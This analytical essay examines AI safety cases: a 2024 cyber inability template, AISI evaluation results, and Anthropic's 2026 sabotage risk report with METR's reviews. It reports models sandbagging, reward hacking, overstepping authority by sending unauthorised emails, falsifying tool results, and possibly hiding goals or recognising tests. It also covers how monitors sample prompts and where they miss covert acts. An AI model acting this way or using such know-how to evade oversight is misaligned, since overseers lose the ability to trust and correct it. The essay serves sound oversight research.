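California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers similar ground. OpenAI uses the same framework as the public safety framework that California requires and as a public summary of the one that the EU code requires. It also treats its Model Report as the equivalent of California's "transparency report". The main difference in OpenAI's account is that its commitment to update a Model Report if the basis for accepting a model's risks weakens after release, for example because a new tool undermines it, covers only models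 subject to the EU's AI Act.

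## A British template for arguing that a model cannot enable serious cyberattacks

A Model Report has to give reasons for accepting a model's risks. For cyberattacks, the simplest reason is that the model is not capable enough to give an attacker much help. This is called an inability argument, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could make it. Three of the paper's authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and four at the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). A developer could complete the template without knowing how the model works internally.

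The template is now outdated. When it came out in November 2024, developers largely relied on inability arguments to defend their models. By the end of 2026, AISI's own tests had made such arguments very hard to defend for the strongest models.

### From the main claim to a test score

In outline, the template looks like this:

- **Claim:** releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - **Claim:** the model would not make attackers more capable of known kinds of attack.
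    - **Claim:** it cannot help a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
      - **Claim:** it scores no higher than an apprentice on practice tasks.
        - **Evidence:** test results, with a second review.
      - **Claim:** the practice tasks and the pass mark are suitable.
        - **Evidence:** experiments with people; expert opinion.
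      - **Claim:** the tests drew out the model's full ability.
        - **Evidence:** records of how the evaluators prompted and trained it.
  - **Claim:** the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.
    - **Evidence:** monitoring for new attacks; a procedure for revising the safety case; a procedure for taking the model offline.

The main claim doesn't include a numerical risk threshold. Goemans and colleagues thought that nobody could yet evaluate one reliably, and that a number would make the evidence seem more rigorous than it was. They also left it to others to weigh the model's benefits and decide how much risk is acceptable. A reader therefore can't tell from the claim how much risk would be too much, just as a reader of the ventilator argument can't tell what counts as "timely".

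The first inference is that every attack is either conventional or novel, so a model that poses no unacceptable risk of either kind poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues treat this as logically true, but their definitions don't cover every attack. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and already in use, while a novel attack uses methods that nobody yet knows. A technique that researchers have described but no attacker has tried fits neither definition.

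For conventional attacks, the developer then draws up scenarios, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. The attacker in the worked example is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and a few weeks. The model must not raise this person's ability to that of an apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. The developer should test at least the easiest scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

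A person who fails an easy task will usually fail harder ones too, because human skills tend to build on each other. This inference is less safe for AI. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A model could therefore fail the easiest scenario and still help with a more difficult one. The list of scenarios may also be incomplete, since governments keep some methods of attack secret.

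Another weakness is that the template measures the model's help in levels of skill. If the model let an expert carry out ten times as many attacks, the template would not count this as an increase in ability, because the person would still be an expert. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that later work should cover the number of attacks as well as their sophistication, and should include systems that attack on their own.

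Evaluators cannot test a model by having it attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks as substitutes. In this template, the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text in a target system. If a model does badly on these challenges, evaluators infer that it would be of little use in a real attack. This inference fails if the challenges are a poor guide to real attacks, or if the pass mark does not match what human apprentices can do. Evaluators could set the pass mark through experiments with people, but volunteers may try less hard than criminals.

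Real attacks also require many steps in sequence, while each exercise tests a few skills in isolation. Passing every exercise would therefore not prove that a model could complete a whole attack. This limitation matters less for an inability argument, because a model that fails at the separate steps will probably fail at the sequence too.

Goemans and colleagues record reasons for doubt like these as "defeaters". One of the eight they list is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model performs badly on.

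### Whether the tests drew out the full ability

The test result is the easiest claim to support, because a reviewer can check the records. It is harder to show that a low score means low ability, because the evaluators may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

How hard evaluators should try to draw out the model's abilities depends on the attacker. If the scenario involves skilled attackers, evaluators should give the model suitable tools and extra training, and keep improving both until further work gains little. A state with private data on software weaknesses may still get more out of the model than they can. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting a cautious pass mark to allow for this.

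Goemans and colleagues propose fine-tuning to counter sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability. They would train the model further on examples of successful solutions, which should make it show any ability it had been hiding. If the examples suit the model badly, however, its score would stay low even though it could solve the tasks in its own way. The template relies on behavioural evidence even for the claim that the model isn't sandbagging, though this is the claim that studying the model's internal workings could help most to support. Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024.

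A run of failures can also mislead. A model with a 10 percent chance of completing an attack on each independent try would fail ten tries in a row about 35 percent of the time, and a tester might conclude that it could not do the task. An attacker who made 20 tries would have an 88 percent chance of at least one success.

### How confidence falls as claims add up

Each claim in the template is either true or false, but a developer will have some doubt about most of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify that doubt for part of the template, using a method called Assurance 2.0.

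Suppose that a claim needs three sub-claims to be true, and that a reader is 90 percent confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, her confidence in all three together is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

If she does not know how they are related, she can add up the doubts and subtract them from 1:

1 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.70

Unlike the first method, the second does not assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. It gives a minimum for confidence in the whole, and confidence is that low only if no two sub-claims can be false together. If all three would fail for the same reason, such as one overworked team, confidence in the whole is 90 percent.

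Shared causes of error do more harm when two pieces of evidence serve as backups for each other. If each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. If the same mistake would make both wrong, that chance rises to 10 percent.

Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. With its supporting evidence and assumptions, the claim had seven elements. They gave these invented confidences of between 60 and 90 percent. Multiplying them gives about 17 percent, and adding up the doubts gives a floor below zero, which tells the reader nothing. For 95 percent confidence overall, each element would need:

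0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

A case with 30 such elements would need 99.8 percent confidence in each. It is hard to be that confident that executives would switch off a profitable model within a day.

This arithmetic also usually lowers the figure when a developer splits one vague claim into ten explicit ones, even though the argument has improved. Assurance 2.0's inventors recommend using the figures mainly to compare versions of an argument. Barrett and colleagues agree, and cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively.

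Barrett and colleagues tried getting the probabilities from a panel of 50 simulated experts, all played by the same small language model. The panel estimated a 67 percent chance that developers' reluctance to shut a model down would undermine the safety case. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, so the estimate is reproducible. But the experts' agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

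Their proposals for presenting confidence to executives and regulators are more useful. They recommend a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among outside reviewers and the numerical confidence. Readers could then see whether a low overall figure comes from problems in the tests or in the reasoning. A reviewer could add a signed statement explaining why she thinks her judgement is sound, which doubts she explored and what evidence would prove her wrong. Terms such as "unacceptable risk" should be defined in money or lives. A 10 percent chance of harm should be stated that way, because calling it "90 percent safe" encourages people to take the risk.

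Barrett and colleagues also suggest including a probability in the main claim, such as "the chance of cyber harm above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage." Buhl and colleagues' sketch has a claim of this kind. Such a claim would be harder to support than the template's version, but a regulator could say what would violate it.

### The scores that overtook the argument

The worked example depends on the model staying at or below apprentice level. AI models completed under 9 percent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50 percent in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed more than 85 percent when AISI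 tested it in April 2026. Several other leading models did about as well.

The template asks for a comparison with the scores of human apprentices, which these figures do not quite provide. But if a model solves most apprentice-level tasks, a developer would struggle to argue that it cannot raise a beginner to that level. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the same model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of those before April 2025.

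AISI had also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 could be chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts, that the earlier version had failed to complete. A safety case for Mythos Preview written in April might therefore have been out of date in May, even though the model's name had not changed.

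In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety policy. A developer that rates a model at that level can't also argue that the model is unable to enable serious attacks.

AISI saw even stronger results in December, when it tested three OpenAI models on a harder simulation with better security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

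Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats, including that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that the simulation had no human defenders. An error in the simulation's network also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

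These caveats do little to rescue the inability argument. Goemans and colleagues define inability as what a model cannot do even without safeguards, so the claim should be tested without them. The tests had no defenders, so the result shows less about well-protected targets, but the template requires the model to fail at the easiest attacks.

AISI's December results also bear on the other branch of the template. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called novel AI-enabled attacks speculative and proposed watching for them after release. Help Net Security reports that the models devised new techniques during the test, something AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. This happened in a simulation, not in an attack on the public, but a developer with such a model has reason to look for novel attacks before release as well as after.

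The 2024 argument no longer works for the strongest models because their scores passed the threshold, not because its logic was mistaken. Developers of these models now have to argue from safeguards or the models' own behaviour, and test scores alone cannot support that argument.

### Whether an explanation would have given earlier warning

The tests gave warning, since success on apprentice-level tasks had been rising for years, but they were less helpful about timing. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

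Suppose a developer decided in November 2025 that its models would become dangerous once they could complete tasks four times as long. That is two doublings, which would take 16 months on the first estimate and about 9 on the second. A safety case written to last a year would have been sound only on the first estimate.

AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, to keep results comparable over the years, and it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so those tasks could no longer measure the full extent of its ability.

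One episode suggests that explaining why a model failed a test can help readers judge whether the failure is evidence of inability. In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI reported that the model had got stuck in the part of the simulation made up of ordinary computer systems, so its failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed the same simulation a month later. AISI based its explanation on the record of the attempts, without studying the model's internal workings. That was enough to warn readers against treating the failure as evidence of inability, as a developer could have done.

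Explaining a failure can also help predict how long it will last. If a model fails because it runs out of time, a customer with a bigger budget may soon succeed with the same model. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the largest budget AISI tried, which suggests that some of the model's failures had this cause.

An explanation of one model is less informative about the next. Studying GPT-5.6 Sol might have shown why it failed the hardest simulation, and perhaps how close it came, but could not have measured the ability of GPT-6 Astra. Harder tests would probably have given earlier warning of the overall pace of improvement than explanations would. A regulator reading an inability argument could still reasonably ask the developer why the model failed each important test.

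### The objections of safety engineers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the template and similar work on frontier AI from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. Developers borrowed the safety case because it had worked in industries such as nuclear power. If they leave out the methods that made it work there, its success in those industries is no longer a reason to trust their version.

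One complaint is that the template's diagram places the evidence directly beneath the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect them. The reader has to work out how a monitoring plan supports the claim. A monitoring plan can't show that there is no risk, because monitoring detects an attack only once it has begun. At best it limits the damage, which would make this part of the template a control argument.

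Barrett and colleagues had already supplied a possible argument in 2025. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer can detect a new kind of attack within a day, revise the safety case within five more and take the model offline within another.
2. No novel attack in the past has caused losses of more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection.
3. A novel attack that uses AI will therefore not do so either.

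Writing out the argument shows readers what to question. Attacks by people may be a poor guide to attacks that use AI. The second step ignores losses from before detection, though some past attacks went undetected for weeks. The conclusion is also weaker than the original claim of "no risk", because it allows for harm of up to $1 billion.

Feakins and colleagues are right about the diagram, whose bottom branch looks as well supported as the others but is much weaker. Goemans and colleagues could reply that their text explains what each piece of evidence is for. They had also already recorded two of the main doubts, that harm may outpace monitoring and that developers have strong reasons not to shut a model down. They add that nobody can effectively take an openly released model offline, since other people will have copies.

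More broadly, they complain that such work concentrates on whether to deploy a finished model. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that the lack of crashes in testing is only part of the case. In their own example, which covers dangerous weapons and deceptive models, each hazard has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. These could include changes to a model's training data.

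Goemans and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this too. They acknowledge that their template is for deployment decisions and that earlier decisions also matter, and their procedures for monitoring and withdrawal apply after release. An inability argument also depends less on a model's history than other arguments do, because careless development does not make a model more dangerous if it cannot help an attacker.

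The training history helps a reader decide whether to believe the claim. For example, if the developer had trained the model to refuse cyber tasks, a low score might reflect refusals rather than inability. A company can also produce training records without understanding the finished network, as EASA's learning assurance shows.

Preventing the danger during development may be harder for cyberattacks than for some other risks. AISI describes software engineering as a related skill. Using results from METR, a research non-profit, it calculates that the length of software tasks models can complete has been doubling every 4.2 months, which is close to its own figure for cyber tasks. If the two abilities grow together, a company that trains a model to program better may also make it better at hacking.

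### Paper safety

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They link this to an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. By their account, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

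The template could have this effect because its main claim is in place before anyone runs a test, and everything below that claim is there to support it. Barrett and colleagues share this concern and describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the authors may set out to show that a system is safe rather than find out whether it is.

Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. This answers only part of the objection, since a team can collect evidence for years and still select what suits its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues propose appointing opponents to find flaws, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company, and finally outside it. They compare this to a court, where a prosecutor's bias offsets that of the defence lawyer. They report that one outside review of a missile-defence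 system discovered a risk of accidental launch.

In a trial, the prosecutor can examine the evidence, and the judge works for neither side. An AI developer usually controls access to its model and decides for itself whether to release it. Outside opponents will therefore achieve little unless the developer gives them real access and lets them publish their disagreement. This is one reason to look closely at METR's later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

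Greenblatt's alternative still requires somebody to decide what the collected evidence means, and without a written argument, outsiders can't see how they decided. When AISI's scores rose, a reader of the template could identify the claim that no longer held and everything that depended on it. Greenblatt could fairly answer that a table of test scores would have given the same warning with much less work.

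## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports, which are written arguments about the dangers of its own models. By February 2026 it could no longer argue only that its models were incapable of serious harm, because its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could do many tasks that take a human specialist hours, and Anthropic's staff used it heavily. The company argued that training had not given the model dangerous goals, that tests would have revealed such goals, and that safeguards would contain most of what the tests had missed. This is mainly what Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* calls a trustworthiness argument, the type that depends most on knowing how a model works.

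In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models from that summer posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, is the first under version 3 of the company's safety policy and covers four kinds of catastrophic risk across all its models. Its section on sabotage is nearly identical to the *Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic published separately for Opus 4.6.

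### The argument about sabotage

Anthropic defines sabotage as a model's unprompted use of powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model could falsify the results of safety research. Anthropic prioritises sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, for instance from 2 percent to 3 percent.

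Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. A model with a dangerous coherent goal would pursue it across many different situations and try to keep people from finding out. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in certain narrow situations. Arranged in the CAE notation, with each piece of evidence marked by type, the argument looks roughly like this:

- **Claim:** the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible.
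  - **Claim:** Opus 4.6 has no dangerous coherent goals.
    - **Claim:** Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce such goals.
      - **Behavioural evidence:** the record of earlier models; experiments in training models to misbehave.
      - **Explanatory evidence:** an analysis of what the training rewards.
    - **Claim:** the alignment assessment found no sign of them.
      - **Behavioural evidence:** simulated scenarios; monitoring of real use; outside tests.
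      - **Explanatory evidence:** a study of the model's internal workings.
    - **Claim:** Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from the assessment.
      - **Behavioural evidence:** its errors on complex tasks; tests of covert behaviour; trial audits of misaligned models; checks on the models used as graders.
      - **Explanatory evidence:** the study of internal workings; tests that suppress the model's recognition of tests; experiments on its written reasoning.
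  - **Claim:** safeguards would contain most harmful actions that remain possible.
    - **Claim:** the model is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to get past them easily.
      - **Behavioural evidence:** its results without written reasoning; software tests. Anthropic also relies on a staff survey, which is expert opinion.
      - **Explanatory evidence:** the experiments on its written reasoning.

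Anthropic does not think any one of the three claims about coherent goals is enough to rule out such goals. It also considers its case against context-dependent misalignment somewhat weaker, so it assumes some rare forms may exist and relies on the safeguards to handle them.

### Earlier models and the incentives in training

Claude Opus 4.5, the immediate predecessor of Opus 4.6, had been in wide use, and Anthropic had seen no significant warning signs of hidden goals. Anthropic expects Opus 4.6 to have similar goals because its training and abilities are similar. Like Waymo's mileage, this track record is weaker evidence about new software than about old. Anthropic admits that the argument wouldn't cover a model far more capable than its predecessor. A model that misbehaved only when discovery was very unlikely would also have a clean record, but Anthropic thinks models of this generation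 would not develop that behavior without earlier failures that gave some warning.

Anthropic also examined how dangerous goals might arise. Much of a model's later training is reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a grading system rewards success. A task that rewarded gaining influence over the real world might teach a model to seek power. Anthropic believes its tasks are too narrow for that, but it had no precise definition of "narrow". It therefore gave Opus 4.5 extensive information about every training environment, including the full training code, and asked the model to score each environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or sweeping goals in the real world.

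No environment scored above 18. The highest-scoring environments were mathematics problems with inoculation prompting, where the instructions permit a shortcut so that the model does not learn to treat taking it as misbehaviour.

This is useful evidence about the causes of the model's behaviour, but the score is hard to interpret. Anthropic reports no scores for environments that it knew to be dangerous, so 18 might mean that a task is harmless or that Opus 4.5 gives everything a low score. Anthropic could find out which by adding a few tasks that plainly reward gaining power. The grader also failed to run on a small minority of environments. Scores for separate environments don't show what a model learns from all of them together.

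The more familiar danger is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Anthropic's research had found that this can lead to more general misbehaviour. Opus 4.6 hacked rewards about as often as earlier models, apart from a moderate increase in overeager behaviour when operating a computer through its screen.

Anthropic had also tried to create misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, and one model with an implanted goal readily revealed it until researchers trained it not to. This suggests that such models are hard to make by accident. But most of the experiments used weaker models than Opus 4.6, and goals that are hard to instil in a weak model may be easier to instil in a stronger one.

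### What the alignment assessment found

According to Anthropic, the assessment found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking, such as sending unauthorised emails, and sometimes falsified the results of software tools that had failed. In tests where it operated a computer through its screen, it knowingly gave small amounts of help with chemical weapons and other serious crimes. Its overall rate of misaligned behaviour was still comparable to that of the best recent models.

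Anthropic concludes that most of this is overeagerness, well explained by "the simple goal of completing assigned tasks". If so, the incidents don't point to a hidden purpose. Anthropic relies on this explanation to treat a series of worrying incidents as fairly harmless for the purpose of this report. The evidence for it is mostly behavioural. The same incidents would also fit a model that tends to disregard limits on its authority, and that tendency could matter much more once people give the model greater access. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to set tasks in which overstepping the limits doesn't help to finish the job, because a model that was merely eager to finish would then have no reason to overstep them.

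Anthropic doesn't call the assessment comprehensive. Vending-Bench 2, which was designed to test business ability, not alignment, revealed some mildly concerning behaviour that the main assessment had not led the company to expect.

### Whether the model could have hidden its goals

An assessment that finds no problems is weak evidence if the model could recognise the tests and behave well only in them. Anthropic calls this the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments. Recognising a test had a moderate effect on Opus 4.6's behaviour, mainly on its willingness to go along with misuse. Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic by using the same instructions and tools its staff use, and it also studied records of real use.

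Anthropic also takes reassurance from Opus 4.6's clumsy mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files, even in programming work for which it had trained the model heavily. Hiding a goal across thousands of monitored conversations would take great reliability, and the company argues that a model this error-prone would have slipped up somewhere. But AI models' abilities are uneven, as AISI noted of cyber tasks, so errors with dates are only indirect evidence about deception, as Anthropic acknowledges.

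A test called SHADE-Arena measures covert ability more directly. Evaluators instruct a model to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 percent of the time when a monitor could see its written reasoning, more than other recent models. Anthropic infers that a model with a real hidden goal and similar ability would almost certainly be caught. That is reasonable if the model acts repeatedly. With independent attempts, the chance of succeeding five times in a row is:

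0.18⁵ ≈ 0.0002

The chance for a single attempt, however, is nearly one in five. Anthropic also did not fine-tune the model to draw out its full ability, a step that Goemans and colleagues recommend in their template for cyber risk. Anthropic had no confidence in the result of a second test, of whether a model could misbehave rarely enough to escape notice, because the test drew out so little of the model's ability.

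To check the assessment itself, Anthropic tried its methods on models that it had made misbehave:

| Models under audit | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden flaw | Human investigators found the flaw and its cause. | A much weaker model than Opus 4.6 |
| Versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to behave oddly | An automated auditor caught 7 of 10. | One of the three it missed was quietly underperforming on research. |
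| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 with subtle misalignment | The auditor rated all four as less aligned than normal versions. | The normal versions also showed some concerning behaviour. |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage Anthropic | A person working with an automated auditor caught all three and did not flag two harmless models. | Nobody had explicitly trained them to conceal it. |

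These are the most convincing tests in the report because the investigators were looking for something that was really there, but there are few of them. A method that catches only 37 percent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three 5 percent of the time. The Haiku exercise was the only one in which researchers had worked hard to hide the flaw. The missed case of quiet underperformance matters most, because Anthropic also expects its monitoring to be weak against that behaviour.

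Claude models graded many of the tests, so they might in principle have hidden bad behavior by Opus 4.6. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some of them chosen at random, and found few important mistakes by the graders and no sign of deliberate tampering. They read only a handful of the SHADE-Arena transcripts.

### What interpretability contributed

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, and in principle it could reveal a goal that never shows in behaviour. At Anthropic, interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools. They found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals. Anthropic thinks they would probably have caught such a goal if it was active in many contexts, but not if it was active only in situations they had not studied.

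A rough calculation shows how much that result can support. Suppose that before the investigation someone put the chance of a broad hidden goal at 2 percent, and that "likely" means a 70 percent chance of finding it. After a clean result, the chance is:

(0.02 × 0.3) / (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98) ≈ 0.006

The estimated probability of misalignment falls from 2 percent to about 0.6 percent, a worthwhile reduction but far from proof. If the investigation had only a 20 percent chance of finding a narrower form of misalignment, the same calculation would give 1.6 percent, so the result would barely change anyone's mind.

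Anthropic also used interpretability in the behavioural tests. Researchers can push a model's internal activity towards or away from a concept by adding a steering vector. Anthropic used these vectors to suppress internal signals that might lead the model to treat a scenario as a test, and ran most of the important tests both with and without them. If the model behaves equally well both ways, its good behaviour probably doesn't depend on recognising the test. This inference holds only to the extent that the vectors capture the ways the model recognises tests.

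This second use may be more valuable, because the steering addresses a weakness that all the simulated scenarios share and that more scenarios of the same kind could not fix. The person-weeks of open-ended study add another clean result to many others.

Anthropic gives interpretability modest weight overall. It calls the investigations exploratory and says it doesn't yet understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment from them. It compares this to judging people, where neuroscience can't rule out deception either, so it looks for many kinds of evidence that agree. Among the factors it lists against particular routes to sabotage, interpretability is named only once, as future progress that might expose tampering with training data. Anthropic rates that factor weak. This still goes beyond the 2025 pilot, which by one reader's account used no interpretability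 methods.

Anthropic could have made most of its argument without interpretability. But it would have had a weaker answer to the problem that the model may recognise when it is being tested, and its claim that the model has no hidden goals would have relied almost entirely on evidence from the model's behaviour.

### Hidden reasoning and long tasks

Research has found that models often leave important influences out of their chains of thought, so Anthropic has little confidence that they are complete. It saw no seriously misleading reasoning in Opus 4.6, but says its tools for studying faithfulness in depth "remain limited".

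It instead makes the narrower claim that a complicated plan for sabotage should leave written traces. A model can do some thinking inside the network without writing anything down, but long reasoning, in which each step builds on the last, has to pass through the text.

Anthropic tested whether the exact wording of the model's reasoning carried a hidden code by replacing its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. A paraphrase would have destroyed such a code, and the model should then have done worse, but it did equally well. Although researchers got this result by counting correct answers, it is explanatory evidence because they changed one step of the process to find out what that step does. Anthropic had no such test for sabotage and assumes the result carries over from mathematics.

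However, in another experiment, researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler and Opus 4.6 still gained a little from it, so the model does some useful computation that the text does not show. Anthropic considers this hidden reasoning much weaker than written reasoning, because it can't build up through many steps.

During training, Anthropic also saw what it calls answer thrashing. The model worked out that one answer was correct, went back and forth in apparent confusion, and gave a different one. The model's text showed the conflict but did not explain why it gave the wrong answer.

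The claim that Opus 4.6 can't carry out long, complex plans has less support. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so the tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. It sped up one piece of code 427-fold, well above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought three months of better tooling could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher. The company called its case for ruling out this level of ability "more tenuous than for any previous model".

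### How the claims lead to "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic considers eight pathways, ranging from poor work on safety research to interference in government decisions. For each, it asks how often Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave, how difficult the actions would be, and what might prevent them. Pathways that involve many harmful acts would require a consistent goal, which Anthropic has argued the model doesn't have. If a pathway instead depends on a few very difficult acts, the company thinks the model lacks the necessary abilities.

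Monitoring is also more effective against frequent misbehaviour. An automatic monitor checks at least 10 percent of the prompts that most of Anthropic's staff send through Claude Code, its programming tool. If the monitor recognised every harmful act in its sample, it would catch a single act only 10 percent of the time. The chance of catching at least one of 22 independent acts would be:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

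Staff raise these odds by reviewing code and reporting strange behaviour. But Anthropic had not tested its automatic monitors end to end, and customers outside the company have no comparable monitoring for sabotage.

On all eight pathways, Anthropic gives the model's lack of inclination to pursue them at least as much weight as monitoring, and on three it rates monitoring as only a weak protection. The safeguards therefore could not support the argument on their own if the claims about the model's goals were wrong. Those claims all depend to some extent on the model being a poor deceiver, so they are less independent than they look, and one mistake about its abilities could undermine several of them at once.

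No formula converts these ratings into "very low but not negligible". The phrase is a summary judgement by people who know the evidence well, and Anthropic attaches no probability to it. Buhl and colleagues' sketch does set a numerical limit, one in ten million per year, that a reader can hold the developer to.

Anthropic is more specific about what would undermine the argument. One condition is that a new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4.6 on a test of covert ability. Opus 4.6 failed 82 percent of the time on SHADE-Arena, so a model would have to succeed more than 59 percent of the time there. Another is that a model that has passed the assessment attempts something unexpected and egregiously misaligned. A regulator could use conditions like these more easily than the general examples in OpenAI's framework.

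### Three standards of acceptability

Anthropic applies its rating to both marginal risk and industry-wide risk. Marginal risk is the risk its systems add to that from other developers. Industry-wide risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten developers each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, each would add about 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk, and the industry as a whole would pose an annual risk of about 1 percent.

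Marginal risk alone is a lenient standard, because a developer can meet it by being no worse than careless competitors. Anthropic describes both as "very low but not negligible", but without numbers a reader can't tell whether that label is meant to cover a tenfold difference.

The third standard is a comparison of costs and benefits. Anthropic believes its work meets this standard because the risks are low and staying at the frontier lets it do useful things, such as making safety practices workable for others and informing the public about AI. This argument justifies the company's activities as a whole more than it justifies Opus 4.6. Many people outside Anthropic would dispute the benefits, and most of those exposed to the risk have no say in how the company weighs those benefits. An argument that only the company has accepted is incomplete on Tajouri and colleagues' view of justification.

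### METR's reviews

METR, the research non-profit, reviewed the pilot and then the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether removing them was appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR also received the unredacted Opus 4.6 report, so it could judge evidence the public could not see.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the version of 3 March, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but considered some sub-claims weak and wanted more analysis in places. It agreed partly because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for weeks without a serious incident. METR had less of that record to draw on in its earlier review of the 11 February version.

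A few weeks of public use is good evidence against frequent, obvious misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence against rare or well-hidden misbehaviour, which was the report's main subject. METR relied partly on this evidence to reach the same conclusion as Anthropic, so its agreement doesn't show that Anthropic's own argument was sufficient. A regulator who had to decide before release would not have had this evidence.

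METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised a concern about "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which would leave little in a model's chain of thought for a monitor to find. Anthropic partly concedes this in its February report, writing that a model might quietly underperform when both the incentive and the means are obvious without any thinking, and that monitors would then have nothing to detect. For those cases, Anthropic relies on other evidence, chiefly that the model doesn't seem inclined to underperform in this way.

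METR was much more critical of another part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In May, METR published two versions of its review of that part. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, which relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff.

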